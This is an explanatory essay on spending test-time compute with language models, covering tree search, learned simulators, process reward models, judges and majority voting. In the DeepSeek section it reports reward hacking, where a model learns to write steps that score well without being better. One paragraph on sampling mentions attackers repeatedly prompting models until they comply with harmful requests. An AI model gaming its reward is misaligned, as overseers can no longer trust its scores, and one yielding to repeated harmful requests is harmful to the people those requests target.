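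A language model also chooses from a finite list, its vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 tokens (words and pieces of words). But one token is rarely a step in an argument, and a search that branched at every token would have to go thousands of levels deep. Sentences are a more natural unit, but there are too many to list. Even if only three tokens were plausible at each place in a 20-token sentence, there would be about 3.5 billion plausible sentences. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) lists this difference among the reasons developers long put their computation into training language models instead of searching with them.

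Jang's main point is that PUCT, the rule AlphaGo Zero uses to decide where to search next, doesn't work for language because there are too many possible sentences. PUCT relies partly on comparing how often the search has visited each move. In the earlier example with three Go moves, visit counts of 12, 3 and 1 led it to search the neglected second move next.

Suppose the moves are sentences, and the program samples a new one from the language model at every visit. After 16 visits it has 16 different sentences, each visited once. In the exploration bonus U, the factor √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)) is √16 / 2 = 2 for every sentence, so the counts don't distinguish between them. Each sentence's average value Q comes from a single estimate, which later visits would have corrected in Go. If the program chooses the most visited option at the end, as AlphaGo Zero does, all 16 sentences tie.

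The policy's probability P doesn't help either, because a sentence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and is usually very small. If a good sentence has a probability of one in a billion and the search has not yet tried it, its bonus with *c* at 1.5 reaches 0.1 only after about 4.4 × 10^15 visits to the position. A Go move with a probability of 1% reaches the same bonus after 45 visits. Because the bonus for sentences is negligible, PUCT picks whichever sentence has the highest single estimate, so the search is effectively sampling some continuations and keeping the one that scores best.

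Jang said that with a language model "you're most likely never going to sample the same child more than once." He also suspected that PUCT would be too greedy, favouring obvious thoughts that are correct but don't solve the problem. However, he did not rule out lookahead returning in another form, and he thought mathematics was a better candidate for it than, say, a business negotiation.

The counts work again if the program samples a handful of candidates once and treats them as the only legal moves, because later simulations then return to the same few. However, the search can then never find a step that the model did not propose at the outset. For some tasks this seems to matter little. *Agent Alpha* (Tang, Chen and Lan, 2026) describes a system that operates a computer through its screen and merges candidates that do the same thing, such as clicks two pixels apart. Its success rate rose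 steeply as the number of candidates per state went from one to five, and then levelled off. Its version of the selection rule omits P. But a screen offers a limited number of sensible things to click, and five sampled sentences are much less likely to include the key idea of a hard proof.

### MuZero: search without the rules

MuZero, introduced by Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), is the best counterexample to the claim that search needs an exact simulator. It replaces the rules with a neural network in three parts. The first turns the current board or screen into a hidden state, a list of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and a move and returns the next hidden state, along with any immediate reward. The third predicts a policy and a value from each hidden state, and Monte Carlo tree search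 proceeds much as before. Training requires only that the hidden state yield good predictions of policy, value and reward several moves ahead, not that it describe the board.

MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero, which was given the rules, in Go and matched it in chess and shogi. It used the list of legal moves only at the root of the search tree, because the network quickly learned not to predict moves that never occur. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero with searches of about 0.1 seconds, but in Go its learned simulator still kept pace with a perfect one when both had 10 seconds per move. Small errors did not accumulate enough to ruin the deeper searches.

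With its learned simulator, MuZero gained much less from searching in 57 Atari video games than it did in Go, which is a more orderly domain. It set a new record on the Atari games, but search during play contributed little to that record. Scores improved slightly up to about 100 simulations per move and then stopped improving. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned simulator was less accurate for Atari than for Go. They also note that the policy played well with a single simulation, so it may already have learned most of what search could add.

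MuZero also relied on the rules more than the phrase "planning with a learned model" suggests. It trained on games played under the real rules, with a fixed list of moves and an undisputed result, and in board games it drew about two billion training examples from them. Developers who wanted a similar model of online shops or customers would have to collect data from real shops and customers, including data on the system's mistakes. So MuZero doesn't need exact rules during play, but it still needs an environment where it can practise many times and make mistakes without doing much harm.

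### Cicero: planning over moves, talking in sentences

Brown and colleagues at Meta combined language and search before o1 in Cicero, which they presented in 2022. Cicero plays Diplomacy, a board game about Europe before the First World War. Each turn, seven players negotiate in private for 5 to 15 minutes, then all write down their moves at once. The rules determine the result exactly. If an army in Budapest and an army in Warsaw both try to enter Galicia, both stay where they are, but if a unit in Vienna supports the army from Budapest, that army gets in.

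Cicero planned over those moves and used language to carry out the plan, by asking for support or proposing an alliance. The planner worked with a finite list of orders on a known map, so it avoided the problem of unlimited sentences. According to the *Stanford CS25* lecture, Cicero played 40 games in an online league with 82 people. None of them identified it as a program, although one joked about it.

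Diplomacy's exact rules didn't determine what the other players would do. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, a program can learn an unbeatable strategy by playing itself. Brown explained that this guarantee fails once cooperation matters, and that a program trained only by playing itself would negotiate in a language people couldn't understand. Cicero needed 50,000 human games to learn how people talk and behave. It is a good precedent for combining language with search in domains where the conversation is about actions governed by rules, such as scheduling or trading. It offers little guidance for writing an essay, where the sentences are the moves. Brown also said that one could imagine searching over sentences, but Cicero's planning didn't depend on that.

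### Language models as their own simulators

In 2023 researchers began to ask whether the language model itself could replace the missing simulator. In Reasoning via Planning (RAP), one model both proposes actions and predicts the state each would lead to, while Monte Carlo tree search decides which to follow. "Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model" reports that RAP enabled a much weaker model, with 33 billion parameters, to beat GPT-4 with chain-of-thought prompting on Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks in a given order. But Blocksworld has a few exact rules and a short list of legal moves, so it is much closer to a board game than most language tasks are.

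Tree of Thoughts, from the same year, has the model branch over intermediate thoughts and judge which are worth continuing. *Lookahead-R* (2026) points out that both methods simulate steps of textual reasoning and do not predict what will happen when an agent runs a tool. The double role has also spread to agents, where *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) calls it a common approach. It is appealing on websites because an imagined click can't delete anything, but *WebSynthesis* (2025) notes that such methods depend heavily on how realistic the predictions are.

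Language models vary widely in how accurately they simulate an environment. Li and colleagues report that models trained to predict the next state do so correctly about 99% of the time in structured text games, but markedly less often on a simulated shopping site. Models merely prompted to act as simulators do much worse. Even with 99% accuracy at each step, if errors were independent, a forecast of ten steps would be entirely right 90% of the time, and one of 300 steps, the length of a long Go game, only 5% of the time. WebDreamer, which has a language model imagine the result of each candidate click, looks just one step ahead because errors compound, and its performance declines over longer horizons. Such short lookahead brings modest gains. In one test on Android phones, adding a trained simulator with 8 billion parameters raised success by 7.4%.

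A more promising approach, where it applies, is to have the language model write the simulator as a program. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave a model the rules of a game in English and records of random play. The model wrote Python functions that list the legal moves, compute the next state and detect the end of the game, and it revised them until they reproduced the records or its budget ran out. Monte Carlo tree search then used that code to choose moves. The method matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly, in nine of the ten games tested, four of which were invented for the study.

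Such a program can pass its tests and still be unsafe to rely on. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) replicates the advantage over direct play in tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, but finds that a simulator can predict random games accurately and still be inadequate for playing well. Random games may hardly ever reach the situation in which an unusual rule applies, while a search for winning moves may lead directly to it. The approach also requires rules that somebody could write down, which board games and many software tools have but customer behavior does not.

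### Tree search on websites and computers

Agents that search by acting, going back and trying something else have a mixed record. The usual test is WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on working copies of sites such as a shop, a forum and a code repository. In results collected by Dihan and colleagues, an early tree search solved 19.2% of the tasks with GPT-4o. Two later tree searches reached 35.8% and 37.2%, but ScribeAgent, which uses no tree search, reached 53.0%. One of the later tree searches, *Branch-and-Browse* (2025), also beat the early one on a companion benchmark that relies on screenshots, scoring 32.7% against 26.4%.

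Dihan and colleagues' WebOperator reached 54.6%, and their experiments on a subset of 155 tasks show where the improvement came from. A simple agent solved 74 tasks. Filtering out invalid actions and proposing more varied ones raised this to 85 without tree search. Adding a plain tree search lowered it to 80. The full system, which also had better rules for choosing actions and tested each return to an earlier state in a separate browser tab, solved 93. Differences of five or eight tasks out of 155 could be partly due to chance, but these results show no sign of the enormous gains seen in Go.

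WebOperator's success rate on the full benchmark also rose with its budget, from 24.4% with 5 steps to 54.6% with 20. A step is an action on the site, and the simple agent already generated about nine actions per task. With five steps, many tasks must have ended before any agent could have finished them, so the rise doesn't show only the effect of more search.

A perfect simulator does not necessarily help a language model perform better. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models from 2024 and 2025 an exact clone of their environment, where they could try out actions before taking them. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The average success rate rose from 47% to 48% for GPT-5 and fell from 40% to 36% for GPT-4o. Two of the nine models improved, six got worse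 and one stayed the same. GPT-5 used the clone in only about a fifth of the tasks, and models that had to use it every time did even worse.

Qian and colleagues conclude that the agents couldn't decide when to simulate or what to do with the result. The experiment shows that supplying the simulator is not enough by itself. But it provides little evidence about tree search, because the language model had to make both decisions without a search algorithm. An ordinary search program with the same clone could solve small Sokoban puzzles by brute force.

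Agent Alpha leaves those decisions to an algorithm, and its results are better. It runs Monte Carlo tree search on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, by carrying out candidate actions and comparing the outcomes. With GPT-5.2 it succeeded on 77.3% of the tasks, compared with about 72% for people. Comparing agents that use the same model is more informative. With GPT-5-mini, tree search succeeded on 64.3%, while an existing agent that makes three complete attempts and submits the best one succeeded on 54.3%. The search took about 3.6 times as long. The other agent could have made ten or eleven attempts in that time, but Tang and colleagues did not test it with that many using the same model. The gains from search levelled off after 20 iterations, whereas AlphaGo Zero kept benefiting from thousands.

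They also had to change the search. AlphaGo Zero scores a move by the average of everything found below it, which makes sense against an opponent who will look for weak points. An agent filling in a spreadsheet has no opponent and needs only one path that works, so Agent Alpha keeps the highest score instead. When Tang and colleagues used the average, success fell from 64.3% to 45.4%, well below what three independent attempts had achieved. The scores come from a language model that compares the candidates side by side. When it scored each one separately, success fell to 58.0%.

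## Can a language model judge a half-finished solution?

The scores that guided Agent Alpha were a language model's estimates of unfinished work. Any search that stops before the end depends on such estimates. In games, estimating a position accurately can be much easier than playing well. In language, researchers have tried several substitutes, but none has worked nearly as well.

### Accurate values from a poor strategy

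The simplified poker game mentioned earlier produced a poor strategy but a close estimate of what perfect play would earn. This is probably because the simplification weakens both players, so their mistakes largely cancel out. A half-written proof has no opponent whose mistakes could offset the writer's.

Brown and Sandholm also proved that a search can tolerate small errors in its estimates. Their Theorem 2 applies to a search method called Maxmargin in games like poker, where everyone sees every action. If no estimate is off by more than Δ, the strategy the search finds is at most 2Δ more exploitable than the best strategy it could find by changing play only in the parts of the game it searches.

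The factor of two arises because an estimate can be off by up to Δ in either direction. The best strategy holds every opposing hand to its true value, so no hand earns more than Δ above its estimate. Maxmargin minimizes the largest excess over the estimates, so its largest excess is also at most Δ. But an estimate can be Δ too high, so a hand can earn up to 2Δ above its true value.

The theorem depends on the largest error, so a small average error is not enough. In eight of nine tests, searching with estimated values reduced exploitability more than the basic safe methods did. But in large flop hold'em with 30,000 buckets, exploitability was 30.1 with estimated values and 19.5 with Maxmargin using guaranteed values. A refinement that allowed for errors in the estimates reduced the 30.1 to 10.5.

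Similar arithmetic applies to writing a solution one step at a time. Suppose a program estimates the chance of success after each candidate step and takes the step with the highest estimate. If the estimates are within Δ of the truth, that step is at most 2Δ worse than the best candidate. In the poker experiments, the search used the estimates only once, because it then ran to the end of the hand. A program writing a 20-step solution makes 20 such choices, so even estimates accurate to within 2 percentage points could lower its chance of success by 80 points in the worst case.

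Go programs also search many times per game using imperfect value estimates, but they have an excellent source of training data. Eric Jang said that value estimation in Go is "concrete", because a program can play a game to the end and use the result to learn to judge earlier positions. Developers can repeat this for as many games as they can afford to run.

### Where step labels come from

The usual substitute for a value function in language is a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. To train one, developers need many steps that people or software have labelled as good or bad.

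In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label each line of a model's solution as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral covers lines that are subtly misleading, or valid but unhelpful. One problem was to find a fraction equal to 2/5 whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. The model's solution sets up x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, then writes 5x = 2(3x − 7), then 5x = 6x − 14, and a person labelled each of these lines. They stopped labelling a solution at its first mistake.

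The training set has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or about 11 labels per solution. Labeling was expensive, so the researchers mostly showed labelers wrong solutions that the current process reward model had rated highly. In a simulation where a large model replaced the human labelers, choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as useful.

The finished model solved 78.2% of 500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, by choosing among up to 1,860 sampled solutions to each. It clearly beat both majority voting and an outcome reward model, which learns only from final answers. On 234 newer questions from science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for majority voting.

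However, Lightman and colleagues used the process reward model only to rank finished solutions, by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. They did not test whether it could guide the language model partway through a solution. A step can also be correct without being useful. A proof that √2 is irrational could open with ten true statements that don't help to prove it, and a model that judged only correctness would still score them highly. A value function for Go, by contrast, would give a lower score to a legal move that achieved nothing.

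*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced human labellers with automatic completions, which also brought the labels closer to a value function. A language model with 7 billion parameters wrote eight endings from each step of a solution, and the step counted as good if at least one ending reached the known answer. The method labelled about 440,000 solutions without human work, but it needed a lot of computation. At ten steps per solution, that many solutions would require about 35 million endings.

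Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these labels are noisy. If the model has a 5% chance of finishing correctly from a sound step in a hard problem, all eight endings fail 66% of the time, and the step is labeled bad. If the chance is 50%, the step is almost always labeled good, so the label can't distinguish it from a step with a 95% chance. A false step can also be labeled good if one of the endings corrects the mistake or reaches the answer by luck. Wang and colleagues also describe using the share of successful endings as the label, which keeps more information. But with only eight endings, the standard error of that share can be as high as 18 percentage points, and reducing it to 2 points would take about 600 endings per step.

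Such labels can be useful despite their noise. AlphaGo Zero's value network learned from the result of a single game for each position, and training on millions of positions averaged out the noise. A more serious limitation is that Math-Shepherd's method works only for problems with known answers, while every game of Go ends with a result.

Math-Shepherd's gains were modest. When it chose among 256 solutions to each MATH problem, its largest gain over majority voting was with solutions from LLaMA2-70B, where it scored 44.5% against 39.4%. With DeepSeek-67B, it scored 47.0% against 45.4%. Using its step scores as rewards in training raised a smaller model, Mistral-7B, from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, while rewards from an outcome model raised it to 31.3%.

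In *rStar-Math*, Guan and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search to produce training data. A small language model writes each step as an explanation with Python code, and running the code checks the step. By trying many continuations, the search also finds which steps tend to lead to correct answers. The results train both the model that proposes steps and the process reward model that guides the next round of search, much as AlphaGo Zero's games trained its network.

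*Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, reports that four rounds of this process, using 747,000 problems and millions of generated solutions, brought a 7-billion-parameter model to 90.0% on MATH, above OpenAI's o1-preview. The model also solved 53.3% of the problems on the AIME, a difficult American competition for high-school students. This is good evidence that AlphaGo's training loop can work in language when a computer can check both the steps and the answers. But code can run without errors and still solve the wrong equation, and most reasoning outside mathematics has no code to run.

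### DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempts

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried and abandoned both process reward models and Monte Carlo tree search while developing its reasoning model R1. The company knew the methods well, since several of the researchers behind Math-Shepherd worked there. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains what went wrong.

They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to determine whether a given step was correct. Labels from models might not be good enough, and people could not produce enough of them. Training against a process reward model also led to reward hacking, in which the language model learns to write steps that score well without being better. Retraining the reward model to prevent this would have taken more computation and complicated the process.

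The tree search followed AlphaGo's example. The developers prompted the model to tag its reasoning steps and used a value model they had already trained to guide the search for answers. They then trained both models on the questions and answers from the search before the next round. Because language has so many possible continuations, the developers limited how far each node of the tree could extend, but this could trap the search in solutions that were only locally good. Training the value model to judge single steps was also difficult. Since it guided every step of the search, its weakness made it hard for the system to improve from one round to the next.

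DeepSeek gives no measurements for these attempts, so outsiders can't tell how close they came to succeeding or whether more computation would have made them work. DeepSeek says the failures don't show that these methods can't produce good reasoning models. It found process reward models useful for re-ranking finished answers, and it says tree search with a pre-trained value model can improve answers at test time. But it failed to reproduce the cycle in which search improves the model and the better model improves the search. It instead trained R1's reasoning mainly with rewards for correct final answers.

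Other researchers have since added tree search to that kind of training. *DeepSearch* (2025) cuts the text every 256 tokens, with up to 64 pieces per solution, so it doesn't have to define a step. Its developers tried pieces of 128, 512 and 1,024 tokens, and found that longer pieces made the search less likely to discover correct solutions. DeepSeek's concern about reward hacking has been more persistent. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that because a process reward model is a learned judge, it brings back the vulnerability that developers had removed by checking final answers with fixed rules.

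### How accurate the judge must be

In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) measured how much a bad judge harms a search. They had CodeLlama-13B, a language model for programming, write database queries and short programs that solve grade-school mathematics problems. They compared tree search with re-ranking (their name for best-of-N), in which the judge picks one of several complete programs, and with a method in which the model repeatedly revises its program.

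To control the judge's accuracy, they simulated one that had access to the right answer but reversed its score at random. At an accuracy of 80% or less, tree search consistently did worse than the other two methods. At 90% its performance rose sharply and it began to beat them. With a perfect judge, tree search got 76.2% of the queries right on one benchmark, Spider, compared with 71.0% for re-ranking. It also took at least 10 to 20 times as long.

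The judge has to be this accurate partly because a search usually examines many more wrong candidates than right ones. Suppose 2 of 20 partial programs are on the right track. A judge that is right 80% of the time will, on average, approve 1.6 of those 2 and 3.6 of the other 18, so most of the programs it approves are wrong. At 90% accuracy, half of them are wrong, and at 99%, about one in twelve is.

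Chen and colleagues also tested real language models as judges. Given one correct and one incorrect program, GPT-4-Turbo scored the correct one higher about 76% of the time on two sets of database queries and 94% of the time on the mathematics problems. GPT-3.5-Turbo reached about 90% on the queries once it was shown whether each query ran and what it returned. Tree search with this improved judge still had no clear advantage over re-ranking, scoring 66.0% against 67.0% on Spider and 22.7% against 22.3% on Bird, a harder benchmark.

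So 90% accuracy on pairs of programs doesn't guarantee that tree search will help. The simulated judge made its mistakes at random, while a language model may misjudge the same kind of program every time. Chen and colleagues found that in at least half of the cases where re-ranking succeeded and tree search failed, the judge had scored a wrong program above a correct one. Once a wrong partial program had received a high score, the search committed to it and hardly explored any others.

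The experiment provides only limited evidence about judging half-finished work. For each new step in the search, CodeLlama completed the program several times, and the judge scored the complete versions. This was the main reason the search took 296 seconds per query on Bird, compared with 17 for re-ranking. In a preliminary study, Chen and colleagues had models score the partial programs directly, but the models struggled. The judges of 2024 were also much weaker than the models of 2026, so these results don't show that current models would fail the same test.

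### When deeper search makes worse choices

Research on game-playing programs revealed a related problem around 1980, when Dana Nau and Don Beal independently found that searching deeper with an imperfect evaluation could lead to worse moves in simple mathematical models of games. The effect became known as minimax pathology, after minimax, the rule by which traditional chess programs assume that each side will choose its best move.

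Looking ahead can make a program more likely to misjudge a position. Suppose every available move loses, and the evaluation misjudges 10% of positions, independently of one another. If the program evaluates the current position directly, it wrongly rates it as a win 10% of the time. If it looks one move ahead and takes the best result, it makes that mistake whenever any move is rated as a win, which happens 19% of the time with two moves, 41% with five and 88% with 20. When several moves win, looking ahead is safer than evaluating directly, because the program would have to misjudge all of them to miss the win. Whether errors grow with depth therefore depends on the mix of positions. They did grow in the models that Nau and Beal studied.

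The problem mostly doesn't arise in real games, as the large gains from search in Go and Hex show. Neighbouring positions tend to have similar values, a feature those early models did not include. Positions near the end are often easier to evaluate, and some lines of play reach a definite result. AlphaGo Zero also averages the values it finds, so a single bad estimate has less influence than it would if the program took the maximum.

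Reasoning in language lacks some of these protections. Most ways of continuing a hard problem fail, as in the example where every move loses. Without a reliable checker, even a finished solution doesn't provide a definite result to correct earlier estimates. And because there is no opponent, a search can sensibly keep the highest score it finds, which is also the score most likely to be too high. But Agent Alpha did much better when it kept the highest score than when it averaged, so the benefit can outweigh the bias.

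The poor results at 80% accuracy fit this pattern, but Chen and colleagues compared tree search with re-ranking, not deep trees with shallow ones. Minimax pathology is a good reason not to assume that deeper search will help a language model, but it is only weak evidence that deeper search won't help.

### Newer judges

Many newer judges are generative. They write out a critique before giving a verdict, so they use test-time compute themselves. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) catalogues 42 ways of building verifiers, including several in which a model learns to check its own work. It reports that prompting an ordinary language model to act as a judge often works less well than training one to do so. But judges trained on synthetic critiques can pick up superficial features that go with high scores. The survey compares designs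 and does not measure whether judges have come closer to the reliability of value functions in games.

*PRO-Step* (2026) trains a process reward model for answering questions with a search engine, using step labels from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. Its developers labelled 50 examples by hand and agreed with QwQ-32B on 84% of the steps. They also compared QwQ-32B's labels with those of a frontier model, using a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was 0.82 on steps that gave an answer, 0.52 on searches and only 0.12 on intermediate reasoning.

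Reasoning steps made up 10% of that comparison, so the last figure is uncertain. The developers attribute the figure to the task being subjective, since it required judging whether a piece of reasoning provided new and useful information. But a value function for language would have to make much the same judgment. The result suggests that even capable models can agree about whether an answer is right but disagree about whether an unfinished line of thought is useful.

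*LeanPRM* (2026) takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Each step of an ordinary proof is translated into Lean's language and labelled correct if Lean accepts the translation. This avoids the need for a human labeller, but a bad translation can produce a wrong label. In one example, a step correctly used the fact that x − y divides x^m − y^m, but Lean rejected the translation because it referred to the relevant theorem in a form that the installed library did not accept. The step was therefore labelled as an error in the training data.

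LeanPRM's developers also found that their judge often disagreed with ProcessBench, a test of whether a judge can find the first mistake in a solution. Over three stages of training, the judge flagged an error too early 158, 236 and then 379 times. The developers think this is mainly because the two define errors differently. Their labels count any unjustified step as an error, while ProcessBench counts one only if it affects the solution's validity. They have not tested this explanation directly. If it is right, part of the apparent weakness of such judges comes from disagreement about what counts as a mistake, whereas in Go the rules determine who has won.

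### How often to check

Developers also have to decide how often to consult the judge. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a monkey at a typewriter to illustrate how much computation a reliable judge of half-finished work could save. Suppose the monkey has 26 keys and must type a particular ten-letter word. If a perfect judge checks every letter, the monkey needs about 26 attempts at each one, or 260 keystrokes in all. It needs about 140 trillion attempts at the whole word if the judge checks only complete words.

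With real judges, the savings are much smaller. Chen, Lu and colleagues tested a search that generates several candidate steps (passages separated by a blank line), keeps the best, and extends each by a chosen number of steps before checking again. More than half the time, a process reward model's score changed by less than 1% of its range over two steps, so checking after every step was mostly redundant.

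The best interval between checks depended on the model writing the solutions. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which specialises in mathematics, checking every third step gave about 88% accuracy on 500 MATH problems. Checking every step gave 87.5% and took about four times as much computation. Llama-3.2-3B, a weaker model without special training in mathematics, did best on the same problems with a check after every step. On the harder AIME problems, all the combinations of models tended to do better with less frequent checks once they had a moderate amount of computation. Chen, Lu and colleagues suggest that hard problems benefit from broader exploration, or that the judges' step scores are less reliable on those problems.

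When computation was plentiful, a judge with 7 billion parameters that checked every second step did better than one with 1.5 billion that checked every step. Using the saved computation for a better judge also helped more than using it for extra branches. Chen, Lu and colleagues then adjusted the interval between checks to the difficulty of the task and the available computation. This beat checking every step by up to 3.1 percentage points, and beat best-of-N, which judges only finished solutions, by up to 3.6.

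## How far does sampling many answers go before it stops helping?

Tree search often failed to beat best-of-N, which belongs to the simplest family of methods for using test-time compute. In these methods, the model answers the same question many times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and the developer picks one of the answers. They don't require evaluating partial solutions, and all the samples can run at once. They fail if every sample is wrong, or if one is right but nobody can tell which.

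### Coverage of one problem and of a benchmark

Coverage, also called pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. If one sample solves a problem with probability p, and the samples are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each sample independently has a 1% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct is 10% after 10 samples, 63% after 100 and 99.996% after 1,000. Each extra sample multiplies the chance that none is correct by 0.99, so that chance falls exponentially.

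Coverage of a whole benchmark usually rises much more slowly. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown, Juravsky and colleagues drew up to 10,000 samples per problem on mathematics and programming tasks. The negative logarithm of coverage, which is close to the share of problems left unsolved when coverage is high, often fell roughly as a power law in the number of samples k, a × k^(−b).

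*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how exponential improvement on each problem can add up to a power law across a benchmark. Suppose the values of p, the chance that one sample solves a given problem, are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The expected share of problems still unsolved after k samples is the average of (1 − p)^k, which is 1/(k + 1). That is 9% after 10 samples, 1% after 100 and 0.1% after 1,000. If p were 0.5 for every problem, the unsolved share would already be 0.1% after 10 samples. With an even spread, the problems that remain unsolved after k samples are mostly those with p below about 1/k, and these make up about 1/k of the benchmark.

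Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, coverage follows a power law with exponent b if and only if the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1). When b is small, many problems have p close to 0. With b = 0.3, for instance, each halving of the unsolved share takes ten times as many samples. They also confirmed on 128 mathematics problems that the chance of failing each problem falls exponentially with the number of samples.

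The theory also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception in experiments where attackers repeatedly tried to make models comply with harmful requests. Success against most models followed a power law, but success against Llama 3 8B rose faster. Every request succeeded against that model within the sampling budget, so it had no long tail of nearly impossible cases.

Repeated sampling can greatly increase coverage when a model has a small chance of solving a problem on each attempt. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues found that Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000. The much smaller Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH, although some of that is probably luck, since many MATH answers are small whole numbers that 10,000 guesses will hit. Repeated sampling doesn't help when the chance of success is practically zero. No Pythia model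 solved a single programming problem in 10,000 attempts.

Developers can use this coverage when software can check the answers. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real programming issues with test suites, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. Sampling could also save money. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total, while single attempts with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39.

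### Why a majority vote levels off

When no exact checker exists, the usual method is to return the most common answer. As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability the model gives it, so the vote converges on the model's most probable answer, whether or not it is correct. Accuracy on a benchmark therefore approaches the share of problems on which that answer is correct, a limit that Bay and Yearick (2026) call the modal ceiling in *When More Sampling Hurts*.

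Take two problems. On one, the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and its commonest wrong answer 20% of the time. On the other, it is right 30% of the time, but one wrong answer comes up 35% of the time. The remaining answers in both cases are scattered too thinly to win. A normal approximation gives these chances that the vote is correct:

| Samples | 40% right, commonest error 20% | 30% right, commonest error 35% | Average of the two |
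|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 35% |
| 25 | 91% | 38% | 64% |
| 100 | 99.6% | 27% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 2.5% | 51% |

On the problem with the 35% error, voting helps a little at first because it eliminates the scattered mistakes. With more samples it does harm, because the wrong answer is slightly more common than the right one and wins the vote more often. Coverage exceeds 99.9% on both problems by the 25th sample. On a benchmark split equally between these two kinds of problem, average accuracy rises, peaks and then declines towards 50%. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) shows that such a curve can reverse direction repeatedly.

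The number of samples a majority vote needs depends on how far apart the probabilities of the two leading answers are. If two answers have probabilities p and q, a bound in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) implies that the less common one ties or wins after N samples with a probability of at most e^(−N(√p − √q)²). The squared difference is 0.034 for the problem with the 20% error and 0.0019 for the one with the 35% error, so the second problem needs about 18 times as many samples to reach the same bound.

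The best-known early success of voting came from Minerva, a family of Google models trained on mathematical text. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) report that voting over 64 samples raised the largest model's accuracy on MATH from 33.6% to 50.3%. They argue that voting helps because a problem usually has many possible wrong answers but very few right ones, so the wrong votes are split among different answers. On MATH, 64 samples reached 97% of the accuracy achieved with much larger numbers of samples. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, 16 samples were enough to reach the same percentage.

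Noam Brown shows the Minerva result in his 2026 Stanford slides and comments, "Consensus flatlines before 100 samples". Newer measurements support this. Bay and Yearick analysed 256 samples per problem from a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 500 MATH problems. A single sample was right about 27% of the time. Voting accuracy reached 45% by about 64 samples and barely changed afterwards, while coverage rose to 88%. More than half the samples were correct on only 20% of the problems, so most of the vote's successes came from problems where the right answer was the most common one but fell short of a majority.

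Minerva's results also allow a rough comparison between voting and training a larger model. With voting over 256 samples, the 62-billion-parameter version scored 43.4%, well above the 33.6% of the 540-billion version answering once. The 8-billion version with voting scored 25.4%, slightly below the 27.6% of the 62-billion version answering once. Voting therefore helped the middle model more than an 8.6-fold increase in size, but helped the smallest less than a sevenfold increase. The comparison with the largest model overstates the benefit of voting, because Google gave that model much less mathematical training than the other two. Even so, these factors are closer to ten than to the 100,000 that Brown quotes for games, and voting took 256 times as much computation per question as answering once.

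Brown, Juravsky and colleagues found that coverage can keep rising with more samples while selection barely improves. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the coverage of Llama-3-8B on MATH rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They tried selecting answers by majority vote, by best-of-N with a reward model, and by a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. Over the same range, the largest improvement with any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%. In most of the paper they wrote that the methods level off at about 100 samples, but in the abstract they wrote several hundred.

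These results are from 2024, and the reward model was weak by today's standards. The researchers read 105 solutions that reached the right answer on grade-school problems, and more than 90% contained sound reasoning that a judge could look for, even on problems the model rarely solved.

### A model that checks its own samples

*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that selection can keep improving after voting stops improving. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, produced 200 solutions to each question and then checked them itself. It checked each solution 50 times, each time rewriting it as a theorem with lemmas and proofs, looking for errors, and judging the final answer right or wrong. The average judgment became the solution's score. If the three leading solutions had nearly equal scores but disagreed on the answer, the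 model compared each pair 100 times.

| Test | One sample | Vote over 200 | Vote over 1,000 | Self-checking, 200 samples | At least one of 200 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, 15 questions | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| MATH, 500 questions | 426 | 460 | 460 | 467 | 495 |
| LiveBench Math, 200 questions | 104 | 118 | 120 | 135 | 164 |
| LiveBench Reasoning, 140 questions | 63 | 75 | 73 | 97 | 137 |

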